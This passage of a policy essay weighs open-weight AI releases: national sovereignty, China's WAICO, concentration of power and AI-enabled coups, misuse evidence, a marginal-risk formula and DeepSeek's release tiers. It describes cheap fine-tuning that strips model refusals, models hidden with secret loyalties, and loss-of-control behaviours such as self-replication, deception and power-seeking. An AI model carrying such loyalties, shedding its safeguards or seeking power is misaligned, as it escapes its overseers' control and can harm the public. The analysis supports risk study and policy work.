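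The restrictions might include publishing weights six months after a model goes on sale, requiring a license to use the largest models abroad, or offering more help to members of China's new AI organization. The date is a guess based on the incentives of companies and officials. The restrictions could come sooner, since the Commerce Ministry was already discussing limits in July 2026.

A halt in new releases would not affect copies people already have. How much users would miss newer models depends on what they use the models for. A model from 2026 could keep summarizing medical records for many years, but one that defends a network would fall behind as attackers got better models. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that if other countries needed 12 to 18 months to match the withheld models, China would have real bargaining power during that time, especially over developing countries that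 had built on its technology.

The American government could also interfere with this fallback. In the summer of 2026, it was reportedly considering a trade blacklist for Moonshot and legal liability for American companies that host Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the same government's decisions could then cut a country off from both American closed models and Chinese open ones. They advise governments to store lawfully obtained weights in their own countries, keep enough hardware to run them, and practice switching to them. A ministry that can only use K3 through a hosting company has very little of the independence that open weights are supposed to provide.

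### Private copies

To be independent of a foreign provider, a government needs its own copy of a model's weights, but the weights don't have to be public. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that national facilities could run licensed models as well as open-weight ones. A closed developer could give a ministry a private copy under contract. The ministry could then keep using the model after a dispute, and criminals wouldn't be able to download it.

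Few countries are likely to get such a deal for the strongest models. The developer would have to trust the ministry to protect the weights from theft, and the US government could forbid the transfer. In January 2025 it placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. It dropped that rule four months later but kept the legal power behind it. The US government might also attach conditions, as it did when the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to American technology. Close allies might accept such conditions, but for Brazil or India they could mean giving up some of the independence they wanted the weights for.

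Published weights remain the more realistic option for most countries, and the models already available are good enough for most purposes. A hospital, for example, doesn't need a model that can break into computer networks. The case for published weights is hardest to make for cyber defense, where a country needs a model close to the frontier to keep up with attackers, but publishing such a model would also give it to the attackers.

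## Spreading power

A ministry that keeps its own copy of a model protects its own hospitals and offices. Some supporters of open weights also think that everyone is in danger if a few companies or one government control the most advanced AI, and that publishing weights reduces this danger by giving others similar systems.

Powerful people have always needed other people's cooperation. A president who wants to cancel an election needs officers, clerks and engineers to go along, and some may refuse. If AI could do their jobs, the president would need far fewer of them. AI that speeds up AI research could also give one developer or country a lead that nobody else could close. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use such systems to seize power, even in an established democracy.

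Tse and colleagues list spreading power as one of the benefits of open weights. They expect published models to help new companies compete, let poorer regions adapt advanced AI, and give more people influence over how it is governed. But they say these benefits don't settle whether to release any particular model.

Publishing a model's weights reduces the danger of concentrated power only if people who had nothing as good can use the model to resist whoever is ahead, and if it helps them more than it helps people who would abuse it. Whether it does depends on who is gaining power over whom, which could be a company over governments, one state over others, or a small group over its own country.

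### Open models as public goods

Chinese officials and many writers in developing countries talk less about coups than about the "intelligence gap" between countries that have advanced AI and countries that don't. An article from the World Internet Conference (2026), an organization based in Beijing, warns that countries left out may become "consumers rather than creators" of the technology. In another text, the organization blames the gap on technical barriers, concentrated capital and geopolitics, and proposes cheap, open projects such as DeepSeek as a way to make AI a public good.

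Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can be shut out. Published model weights fit this definition well. But running them takes computing power, which is a private good because a chip that is busy with one job can't do another and its owner can turn customers away.

As a public good, open weights are also available to people who will use them to do harm. A secret police force can download the same model that a health service uses to translate medical advice and use it to read private messages. Gomes, who favors open weights, calls their equalizing potential and their security risks "inseparable".

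### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), that promises to narrow the intelligence gap. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC lists Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa as members, but not India or any European Union country. In November China became the first member to approve the agreement, while the organization was still preparing to start work (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

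WAICO offers its members training, joint research and help in finding suppliers for AI projects. It also plans to encourage countries to build open-source software and models together. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists common technical standards. President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places, as well as cooperation centers with the African Union, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and other groups. Even if only WAICO members took the training places, they would average fewer than 150 per member.

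Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier, and say that WAICO mainly offers access to models, while the bank mainly offered finance. But a country doesn't have to join WAICO to download Kimi K3. Members also get the training and perhaps some influence over standards, which a Council of members will have the power to decide.

Beijing may end up with most of that influence. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports that members can still work with other partners and that joining will not unnecessarily limit their own AI development. SESEC considers it an open question whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's collection of comments, expects China's offer to appeal to countries without leading AI laboratories, which is most of the world. But Costigan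 doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity ahead of its political preferences, citing Taiwan, which is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the launch conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). He was talking about who makes the rules. Having a copy of every published model does not by itself give a country a say in what Moonshot or OpenAI builds next.

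### A company over governments

A company has power over a government that needs something only the company can supply. An essay on the Chinese portal NetEase accuses a few American companies of "digital extraterritoriality" because they decide who may use their models and under what safety standards. Suppose a tax agency relies on one company's model, and the company threatens to leave the country unless parliament drops a bill. The threat is much weaker if the company knows the agency could switch to an open-weight model that does the same work, even if the agency never does.

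Open weights from a competitor can limit a company's power even if the company publishes none itself. For example, Chinese open weights limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can demand from their customers. Open weights also protect customers when a company changes its plans. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI ethics and safety, quotes Kapoor and colleagues' view that open weights are probably essential for this.

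If the agency has to rent the published model from a hosting company, it can still switch to another host of the same model, which should be easier than switching models.

Published weights don't limit the power a company gets from using its own unreleased models. If a company had AI that could outwit regulators or find security holes in government networks, it could profit without selling access to anyone, and the tax agency's freedom to change suppliers would not prevent that.

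### One state over others

The United States and China compete mainly by building strong models, and China would have K3 whether or not Moonshot published it. Publishing the weights therefore does little to balance American power directly. It even gives Americans a copy, although they have less use for one because they already have stronger models.

Other countries gain more. Brazil can resist American pressure more easily if losing American models would hurt it less, and good Chinese models also give it bargaining power. Brazil is better off with two rival suppliers than with one, even though some of the influence Washington loses goes to Beijing. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's attempt to lead on AI rules would have little traction without its popular models.

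Open weights would not prevent a state from using secret models to dominate others by force. An army doesn't have to publish its best system, and its neighbors can't use an unpublished model to defend themselves. Publishing could even increase the danger if it gave an aggressive country with plenty of chips a model that only a cautious country had built.

### A small group over its own country

Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI are the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. Their report, published by the research group Forethought, describes three things that would help these people: AI workers loyal only to the leader, secret loyalties hidden in models that other people use, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

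Published weights may make it easier to get AI workers that are loyal to one person. A closed provider can refuse to build a system that obeys one general and ignores the constitution, but a general who has the weights can fine-tune the model to do this without anyone's permission.

Published weights help a little against secret loyalties. Researchers can examine a public model that the government uses, though auditors have mostly failed to find such loyalties. Researchers also can't examine the government's own fine-tuned version unless somebody gives it to them.

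The best case for open weights is that they could counter exclusive access to powerful AI. If only the president's circle had AI that planned and hacked better than any human expert, judges, journalists and the opposition would be at a severe disadvantage. An open model of similar ability would give them a way to respond. However, conspirators outside the government could use the same model. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that open models will eventually have hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. It would then take fewer people to disrupt a country's politics, for example by attacking its infrastructure at a crucial moment.

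Davidson and colleagues recommend other ways to prevent exclusive access. Developers should check their strongest systems for secret loyalties and share them with several stakeholders, while governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Developers could then give a parliament and a supreme court the same AI as the president without also giving it to every would-be conspirator.

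Supporters of open weights can reply that a president planning a coup would cut off parliament's access first. That is a serious weakness of access through a server. A private copy of the weights would solve this, but parliament would have to obtain it before the crisis.

### Weights without chips

Critics doubt that publishing weights spreads much power. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the complaint that a developer who publishes weights but keeps the training data and computing power to itself has "redistributed an artifact without redistributing the capacity to produce or contest it."

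Large actors also get more use out of a published model. If two countries have the same model, the one with a hundred times as many chips can run roughly a hundred times as many copies. A release helps the smaller country catch up a little if the larger one already had such a model. If neither had one, both gain, but the larger country gains far more.

According to Alex He, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argues that publishing weights does little harm to the company's business because running a leading model well is difficult and running it very cheaply is even harder. Liang has an interest in reassuring investors, but if he is right, releasing weights spreads less power than the phrase "public good" suggests.

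Supporters mainly reply that the cost barrier is falling. Gomes cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of performance has dropped 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and about 40-fold on mid-range tests. At the 40-fold rate, work that costs $40,000 this year would cost $1,000 next year. The newest models can still become more expensive. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* notes that K3 costs more than earlier Chinese open models, though less than the leading American ones.

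Even if models became cheaper to use, only a few organisations would be training them. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes dividing training into pieces that consumer hardware can handle, so that networks of small groups could produce capable models together. If this worked for the largest models, it would answer the objection much more fully than cheap access does.

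The shortage of chips matters more for some purposes than for others. A newspaper that wants to search leaked government documents needs only a few copies of a model for a few days, and can rent the chips. In a war or a race to automate research, a side that can run a million copies has a large advantage over one that can run a thousand, even if both use the same model.

### Who decides what to publish

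Even if everyone could run the models, a few developers would still choose which ones to publish and when, and governments can influence those choices. Alex He notes that neither Xi's speech nor the announcement of WAICO explicitly committed China to open-source models. Leaders of Chinese laboratories said the government was not pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, but officials were reportedly considering export restrictions at the time.

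Companies may run out of money to release open models before they lose permission to do so. Caixin Global's *The Real Flaw in China's AI Strategy* (2026) argues that a company can't publish its models and also earn monopoly profits from them. Investors are losing patience with start-ups whose free models help their competitors, and no sensible newcomer will spend billions on training when it can build on another company's weights. Open weights could prevent a monopoly now but leave fewer companies able to train leading models later.

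However, models that are already public would remain available, including more than 200,000 derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to a count by Kotasthane and colleagues. If one developer stopped publishing weights, others might continue. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts that some Chinese companies will close their models while others keep them open. The American chipmaker Nvidia also publishes weights.

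This reply works fairly well for a government that worries about one company's demands, since it needs only one adequate alternative. It is less reassuring for a country that hopes to keep up with the leaders, because that country needs a steady supply of new models and has no say in whether developers release them.

### Staying a few months behind

Open-weight models have recently trailed the best public closed models by roughly two to six months. How much power this lag gives the leader depends on how fast AI is improving. If the amount of research a model can do in a day doubled every year, a rival three months behind would have about 84 percent of the leader's research capacity. If AI sped up its own development so much that this amount doubled every month, the same rival would have only one-eighth. These growth rates are invented, and the second is extreme, but they show how a short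 delay could become decisive.

Followers can use published models to speed up their own research, but this research also needs chips, so it would help a large rival more than a small country. Supporters could argue more convincingly that people can often check power without equal technology. For example, a court can use an older model to go through a ministry's records, and a tax agency can switch from an abusive supplier to one whose model is slightly worse. But published weights would be a weak defense against a leader whose AI was rapidly improving itself. Other countries would need access to the leader's unreleased systems, or some way to make the leader slow down.

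### Repressive governments and violent groups

The delay gives dissidents little protection from their own governments, because reading millions of private messages doesn't require the best model. WAICO's members include Belarus, Iran, Myanmar and Russia, though membership is not evidence that their police use open-weight models. A developer that publishes weights has no way to keep them from these governments or from violent groups.

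A column in the Taipei Times replies, much as the Z.ai engineer did, that people who want to turn enormous models into weapons would still need immense computing resources. That need may stop a small militia from using such a model on a large scale, but it won't stop a government with its own data centers. The column's argument also conflicts with the reply that chips are becoming cheap enough for everyone. If a newspaper in Nairobi can rent enough computing power to investigate its government, a violent group can probably rent as much. Supporters who use both replies have to show that a small amount of computing power helps the newspaper more than it helps the violent group.

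A new open release may add little to what police can do in the most powerful repressive states, because those governments can get models in other ways. Russia, for example, could train one good enough for surveillance or buy one from a friendly supplier. Its dissidents have fewer options, and they can run an open model on their own laptops without sending their questions to a company. This argument is weaker for poorer dictatorships, which may get their first capable system from a free download.

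The objection most weakens the hope that open weights will prevent a small group from taking over its own country, because the group may already control the police, the army and most of the chips. It weakens the argument about companies and governments, the strongest of the three, much less. An elected government that wants to resist a supplier can usually afford to rent a model, and one that is a few months old is good enough for most of its work. But many such models are already public, so developers have little reason under this argument to publish much more dangerous ones.

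## Misuse: how much danger a release adds

A developer that publishes a dangerous model by mistake cannot undo the release, because it cannot recall the weights or find out who has copies. If it warned the public, criminals would also learn which model to keep.

Critics can make a case against publishing a model without proving that it is dangerous. If a developer waits six months to publish a model that turns out to be harmless, users lose six months of benefits, but the harm from publishing one that turns out to be dangerous lasts as long as the model is useful to attackers. An unsure developer therefore has good reason to wait, provided it will learn more about the risk in the meantime.

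How long a released model remains a threat depends on the kind of misuse. A model that is good at finding security holes becomes less of a threat as people fix the holes it can find. Help with making a pathogen would stay useful to attackers for much longer, because vaccines take time to develop and many diseases still have none.

The downloaded copy also lacks the provider's guardrails, and its built-in safeguards are easy to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that attackers may also use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. These weaknesses would be harder to find in the closed models directly, because the providers control and monitor access.

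### Removing built-in safeguards

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that researchers spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion parameters to about one percent. Others have since removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Removing refusals gets harder as models grow, and it can damage their other abilities. When Hadley wrote in July, nobody outside Moonshot, the developer, knew how well Kimi K3 would resist this.

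Most people who want a model without refusals can download one. In July, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The site took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. Hadley's group asked two such models for help with terrorism. One complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with all of them.

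Researchers have been trying for years to build safeguards that survive this treatment. They often report that a new defense holds up against thousands of steps of further training, where each step is a small adjustment to the weights. But when other researchers attack these defenses, even the best fail after several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. A defense that did last for thousands of steps might still take an attacker only a few minutes and tens of dollars to break.

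Defenses are also hard to compare because researchers test them in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 open-weight models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the larger a model is, the more dangerous ability it gains when its safeguards are removed. If so, the problem will get worse as models grow unless defenses improve.

Filtering the training data works better, but not for everything. Casper and colleagues report that it can greatly reduce what a model knows about biological threats, and that one team did this with less than one percent of the computing power used for training. However, OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best for removing a whole field of knowledge, and much less well for removing a narrow scientific topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. *Artificial intelligence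 and biosecurity* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can partly restore what filtering left out. It also describes an early method of "locking" the weights of models trained on genetic sequences, which makes it harder to restore their knowledge of viruses.

Hacking is a particularly awkward subject to filter because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and exercises but kept general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting security holes, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5 percent. The filtered model still did better than K3, so Moonshot had slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability but had not stopped it.

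### Hacking

The danger a release adds depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed about as well on short tasks as closed models four months older. On a long simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Built-in safeguards barely hindered the testers.

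A few months can make a large difference in AI hacking ability. In February, AISI estimated that the hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete were doubling in length every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The newest closed models have improved faster than this, so their lead may be larger.

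When UK AISI and CAISI tested the hosted version of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting known security holes, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

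The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company by itself if someone gave it a way into the network. The simulation had no human defenders and was built with a route to the target, so a well-run bank would be much harder to attack. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, also found closed models clearly ahead on the hardest tests. It attributes their lead less to basic knowledge than to their ability to keep a long operation going after setbacks.

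The safeguards on the hosted version of K3 had not prevented people from using it for hacking, so publishing the weights removed little protection. Moonshot mainly lost the chance to add better safeguards later.

The comparison with American models also makes K3 look less dangerous than it is. The testers used the American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, which an ordinary criminal cannot arrange. For many criminals, the best alternative to K3 was probably GLM-5.2, which was clearly worse.

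### Biological weapons

The best closed models now contain a great deal of knowledge about dangerous biology. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's biology filters off. They scored higher than every human expert on its knowledge tests. They also did well on task-based tests, but SecureBio considers those results less conclusive. AISI reports that models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting lab work.

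Answering questions about an experiment is much easier than doing it. A beginner may contaminate the samples even with perfect instructions, or may not notice when the model makes a mistake. Researchers disagree about how much this difficulty protects against misuse. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that existing models could already guide a motivated person toward a biological weapon.

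Open-weight models were close behind closed ones in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well.

OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before publishing it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained copies of the model to excel at biological threats and hacking, and gave the biology version a web browser. The retrained copies still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. Retraining the model is the right kind of test because an attacker can do it too. But OpenAI could only test the training methods it had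 in August 2025, and people can apply better ones to the same weights for years.

### Known cases of misuse

The clearest documented harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. Open weights contributed directly to this harm, because people altered the models to produce material that a monitored service would try to block.

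The evidence on language models is harder to interpret. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI helped with operations, involving at least 11 different tools and more than 70 deaths. Hadley doesn't say how many involved open-weight models, or how many of the attacks would have happened anyway. Similarly, a large number of uncensored models on a website shows only that people want them, and some want them for fiction or security research.

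Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025) that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but that this was not evidence of safety because the models were improving quickly. Several open-weight models released since then are much more capable. Misuse is also hard to observe on a private computer, so a lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety for open-weight models than for closed ones. The lack of known cases does still count against the claim that the open-weight models of 2024 and early 2025 were catastrophically dangerous.

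### A formula for marginal risk

Writing marginal risk as a simple formula helps to separate the disagreements:

**Added harm = attempts × (success rate with the new model − success rate with the best alternative) × harm per success − harm prevented by defenders**

The best alternative is whatever attackers would otherwise use, such as an older open-weight model or a closed model whose guardrails they can bypass. The last term should likewise include only the harm that defenders could not have prevented with the tools they already had.

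In an example with invented numbers, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into hospitals and small companies, and each success does $2 million of damage. With the new model, 6 percent of attempts succeed.

| Situation | Success rate with best alternative | Added damage by attackers | Damage prevented by defenders | Net added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alternative, quick defenders | 5% | $20 million | $30 million | −$10 million |
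| Weak alternative, quick defenders | 2% | $80 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Strong alternative, slow defenders | 5% | $20 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Weak alternative, slow defenders | 2% | $80 million | $5 million | $75 million |

The model is equally good at hacking in all four rows, but releasing it reduces harm in one and increases it in the other three. Measuring what the model can do is therefore not enough to tell whether releasing it is a good idea.

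The example assumes that a release doesn't change the number of attempts, but a free, easy-to-use tool may attract new criminals. If 200 people a year attack only because the model is available, and 6 percent of them succeed, they add $24 million of damage. That turns the first situation's net benefit of $10 million into a net harm of $14 million.

Developers can make a release look safer by pointing out that a competitor will soon publish something similar. If an equal model would appear in four months anyway, the release is responsible for only about four months of added harm. This reasoning holds if the competitor will in fact publish. But several developers could each use the others as an excuse and end up releasing models that none would have released alone.

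The choice of comparison matters in the same way. The developer of a model called Beam compared its knowledge of biological weapons with that of 12 open models, including K3, and rated its effect on this and three other major risks as "Limited" (*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)). Other open models are a sensible comparison for estimating what Beam adds, but each release raises the baseline for the next. In the invented example, five releases that each raised the success rate by one percentage point would each add $20 million of damage a year, for a total of $100 million a year.

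The formula gives very different results for rare disasters. Suppose ten groups a year try to start a pandemic, a release raises each group's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and a pandemic does a trillion dollars of damage. The release then adds an expected $10 billion of harm a year. Nobody can measure such a small change in the success rate, so people with the same evidence about biological risk can reasonably disagree about a release.

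### Misuse of closed models

Supporters point out that people misuse closed models too. Hadley's group put requests related to terrorism to 23 open-weight models and four closed ones, and about a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a web search would provide. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, did best. Hadley concludes that the main divide is not between open and closed models. But four closed models are too few for a good comparison, and the testers sent each request only once, without trying to overcome refusals.

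Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards of closed models as well. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a similar result, but adds that removal is far cheaper when the weights are public and that nobody can reverse it. These experiments used old models. When FAR.AI tested four closed models in 2026, the safeguards held in two of them.

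In the formula, weak guardrails on closed models raise an attacker's success rate with the best alternative, so a new open release adds less danger. This argument is convincing when attackers can regularly get a closed model of similar ability to help them. It is much weaker when the guardrails work most of the time, or when the company notices the misuse and closes the account.

The weakness of closed models' guardrails is almost no reason to discount the danger of releasing an open-weight model that leads the frontier. Even if all those guardrails failed, attackers would have only weaker models, and the release would give them a better one.

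### Who can run the largest models

Another reply, which the engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang, is that few attackers could run a model the size of K3. Tse and colleagues partly agree, and expect the danger from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. They distinguish between ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organizations with resources like those of an AI developer.

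Once one team has published a version of an open model without safeguards, other people can rent it cheaply from a hosting company. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The same run cost about $85 with two older closed models from Anthropic.

A responsible hosting company can filter requests and report suspicious customers, but an irresponsible one in a permissive country could offer a model stripped of its safeguards to anyone with an account. Hadley therefore calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". A model's large size probably still reduces the number of attempts, especially by people acting alone who don't want to leave payment records. The argument from size would be stronger if governments made hosting companies check their customers, but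 those rules would not reach attackers who own enough chips to run the model themselves.

Hardware costs would limit access to a leading model as much as to any other model of the same size. But those who could still run it would include criminal organizations and governments, which can do the most damage each time they succeed. A government would gain a great deal from the release if it had chips but no comparable model, and little if it already had an equally good secret one.

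### Private models for defenders

Defenders have some good reasons to want models they can run themselves. Closed American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in, and a hospital may be unwilling to send details of its security holes to a foreign company. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organizations inspect and repair their software, including old systems that receive little attention.

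These examples show that open-weight models are useful for defense, but not how much harm they prevent. Nobody seems to have compared the attacks they stop with the attacks they make possible. Safeguards against attackers can also hinder defenders. The filtering that lowered K3.1 Pro's hacking score presumably also made it somewhat worse at helping a hospital find and fix its own security holes.

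Defenders tend to be slower than attackers. An attacker needs to find only one security hole and can use it the same day. A hospital has to find the hole, obtain a fix, check that it doesn't disable medical equipment and install it on every machine. A release may help a large bank with a good security team and harm a rural clinic that has none, even though both could download the same model. Tse and colleagues accept that the defensive benefit depends on whether defenders can adapt faster than attackers gain better tools.

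Open models currently lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time. AISI describes the lag as a period in which those with access to the best closed models can prepare before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. If a developer released the weights of the most capable model, defenders everywhere would get it on the same day as attackers. The developer could provide most of the defensive benefit with less danger by first giving private access to hospitals, software companies and security agencies.

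Supporters of open weights can object that a clinic in Kenya is unlikely to be on the developer's list, and that June's export order cut off some defenders who were using Mythos. Both problems are real, and they are reasons to choose defenders from more countries and to give some of them copies that nobody can switch off. The case for publishing the weights would be stronger after the defenders had used the model to fix the worst security holes.

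Biology offers fewer defensive uses of this kind. A model might eventually help scientists develop vaccines, but a public health agency can use a closed model or a private copy for that, so it gains little from a release that also gives criminals the model. The agency also cannot protect a whole population as quickly as a software company can send out an update.

### Whether restriction hides misuse

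Gomes argues instead that restricting open weights moves the risk elsewhere. People who cannot get a model legally may use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud services, or turn to providers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI. Gomes limits the claim to restrictions that offer no supervised alternative, such as subsidized access to a monitored service.

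The evidence Gomes gives is real but mostly indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite export controls. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent said they suspected or knew that their employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, and free software lets people run compressed versions of many of them on ordinary computers.

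The smuggling case shows that determined buyers evade controls on chips, and the survey shows that employees ignore office rules, often no doubt to use popular chatbots whose providers can still see what they type. Neither shows what happens when a developer withholds a new model's weights. Most people who wanted that model would have to use it through the developer's servers, where the developer could monitor them. If the developer published the weights, many of them could use the model privately.

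Gomes's own point about local software counts partly against the argument, because a provider can't monitor someone who runs a downloaded model at home. Publishing weights can therefore create the hidden use that Gomes fears. Gomes would deal with this by building supervision into the chips, but chips without it would stay in use for years.

The argument is stronger against banning models that are already public. Millions of people have copies of Qwen and DeepSeek models or can easily get them. If a country made these models illegal, careful hospitals and universities would stop using them, while criminals would keep their copies. Companies that still needed a cheap model might hide their use or turn to a foreign service that ignored the ban. The country would lose many of the models' benefits and much of its ability to see how they were still being used.

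Displacement is a much smaller problem when an unpublished model leads the frontier, since nobody can switch to an equally good model elsewhere. Thieves might steal the weights, and a competitor might train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers. Customers whom the developer refused to serve might also choose an older open-weight model that nobody monitors, but that model would be less capable than the withheld one, and they could have downloaded it anyway.

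## When supporters would withhold a model

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk" on its website. DeepSeek has published its models' weights for years, and Guancha's *DeepSeek First States When It Won't Open-Source* (2026) treats the summary as the company's first written statement of when it would withhold them. On 4 December Guancha noticed that the summary was gone from the site. Its article relies on copies others had saved and gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have dropped it, so the summary is best read as what the company was prepared to promise in early December.

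DeepSeek begins by repeating that it will keep publishing weights. It cites faster research and economic growth, as well as several of the safety arguments for open weights, including outside inspection, local control of data and customizable defenses. According to Beijing News' *DeepSeek Sets a Threshold for Open-Sourcing* (2026), DeepSeek wants to manage the risks of open releases without treating openness itself as a risk.

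### What DeepSeek promised

The policy covers four kinds of danger:

- **Cyberattacks**, mainly a model's ability to carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, meaning help that makes it easier to design, obtain, release or use a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning persuasion or deception that affects large numbers of people or a few very powerful ones.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. Beijing News lists self-replication, deception, seeking power and building other AI systems among the behaviors DeepSeek includes here.

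In each area, DeepSeek tests what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. Liu (2026), in the Chinese article *DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, illustrates the difference between ability and tendency by distinguishing a model that can deceive people but isn't inclined to from one that does it regularly. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but less reassuring for a downloaded one, since whoever has the weights can train the model to have new tendencies.

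DeepSeek approves hosting and publication separately, so it may offer a model through its website and API but keep the weights private. Before publishing weights, it must test the model with the guardrails off.

The test that Liu and Beijing News describe only removes the protections around the model. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss and retrained copies of the model as an attacker might. If DeepSeek only removes the protections, it could conclude that the model is unable to do a task when the model is only refusing to do it.

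The results place the model at one of three levels, which DeepSeek sets by comparing it with the strongest models anyone can download and with the leading closed models. Cheng gives the fullest account of the conditions:

- **L1** is for a model below the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after its normal evaluation.
- **L2** is for a model that equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but is still below the closed frontier. DeepSeek must carry out a "red-line analysis", which compares the remaining risk with limits that no model should cross. It must also apply its protections strictly, favoring those that still work after release, and consider releasing the model in stages. An internal ethics committee must approve publication.
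- **L3** is for a model that equals or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin, which it must document internally.

DeepSeek won't go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable at any level. According to Ifeng Technology's *DeepSeek Discloses AI Systemic Risk Management Policy* (2026), DeepSeek could then pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities.

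### A model with three different ratings

DeepSeek rates each area separately and ignores a model's overall ranking. The scores below, for an invented model, illustrate why. They run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more dangerous abilities.

| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 60 | 75 | 55 | L1 |
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 70 | 58 | L2 |
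| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 62 | 64 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 35 | L1 |

The new model scores 53 on average, while the best closed scores average about 66. But it is more capable of manipulation than any other available model, which the averages don't show.

The biology score doesn't delay the release. For cyberattacks, DeepSeek has to do the red-line analysis and use protections that still work after people download the model, such as removing material about exploiting security holes from the training data. The committee then has to approve the result.

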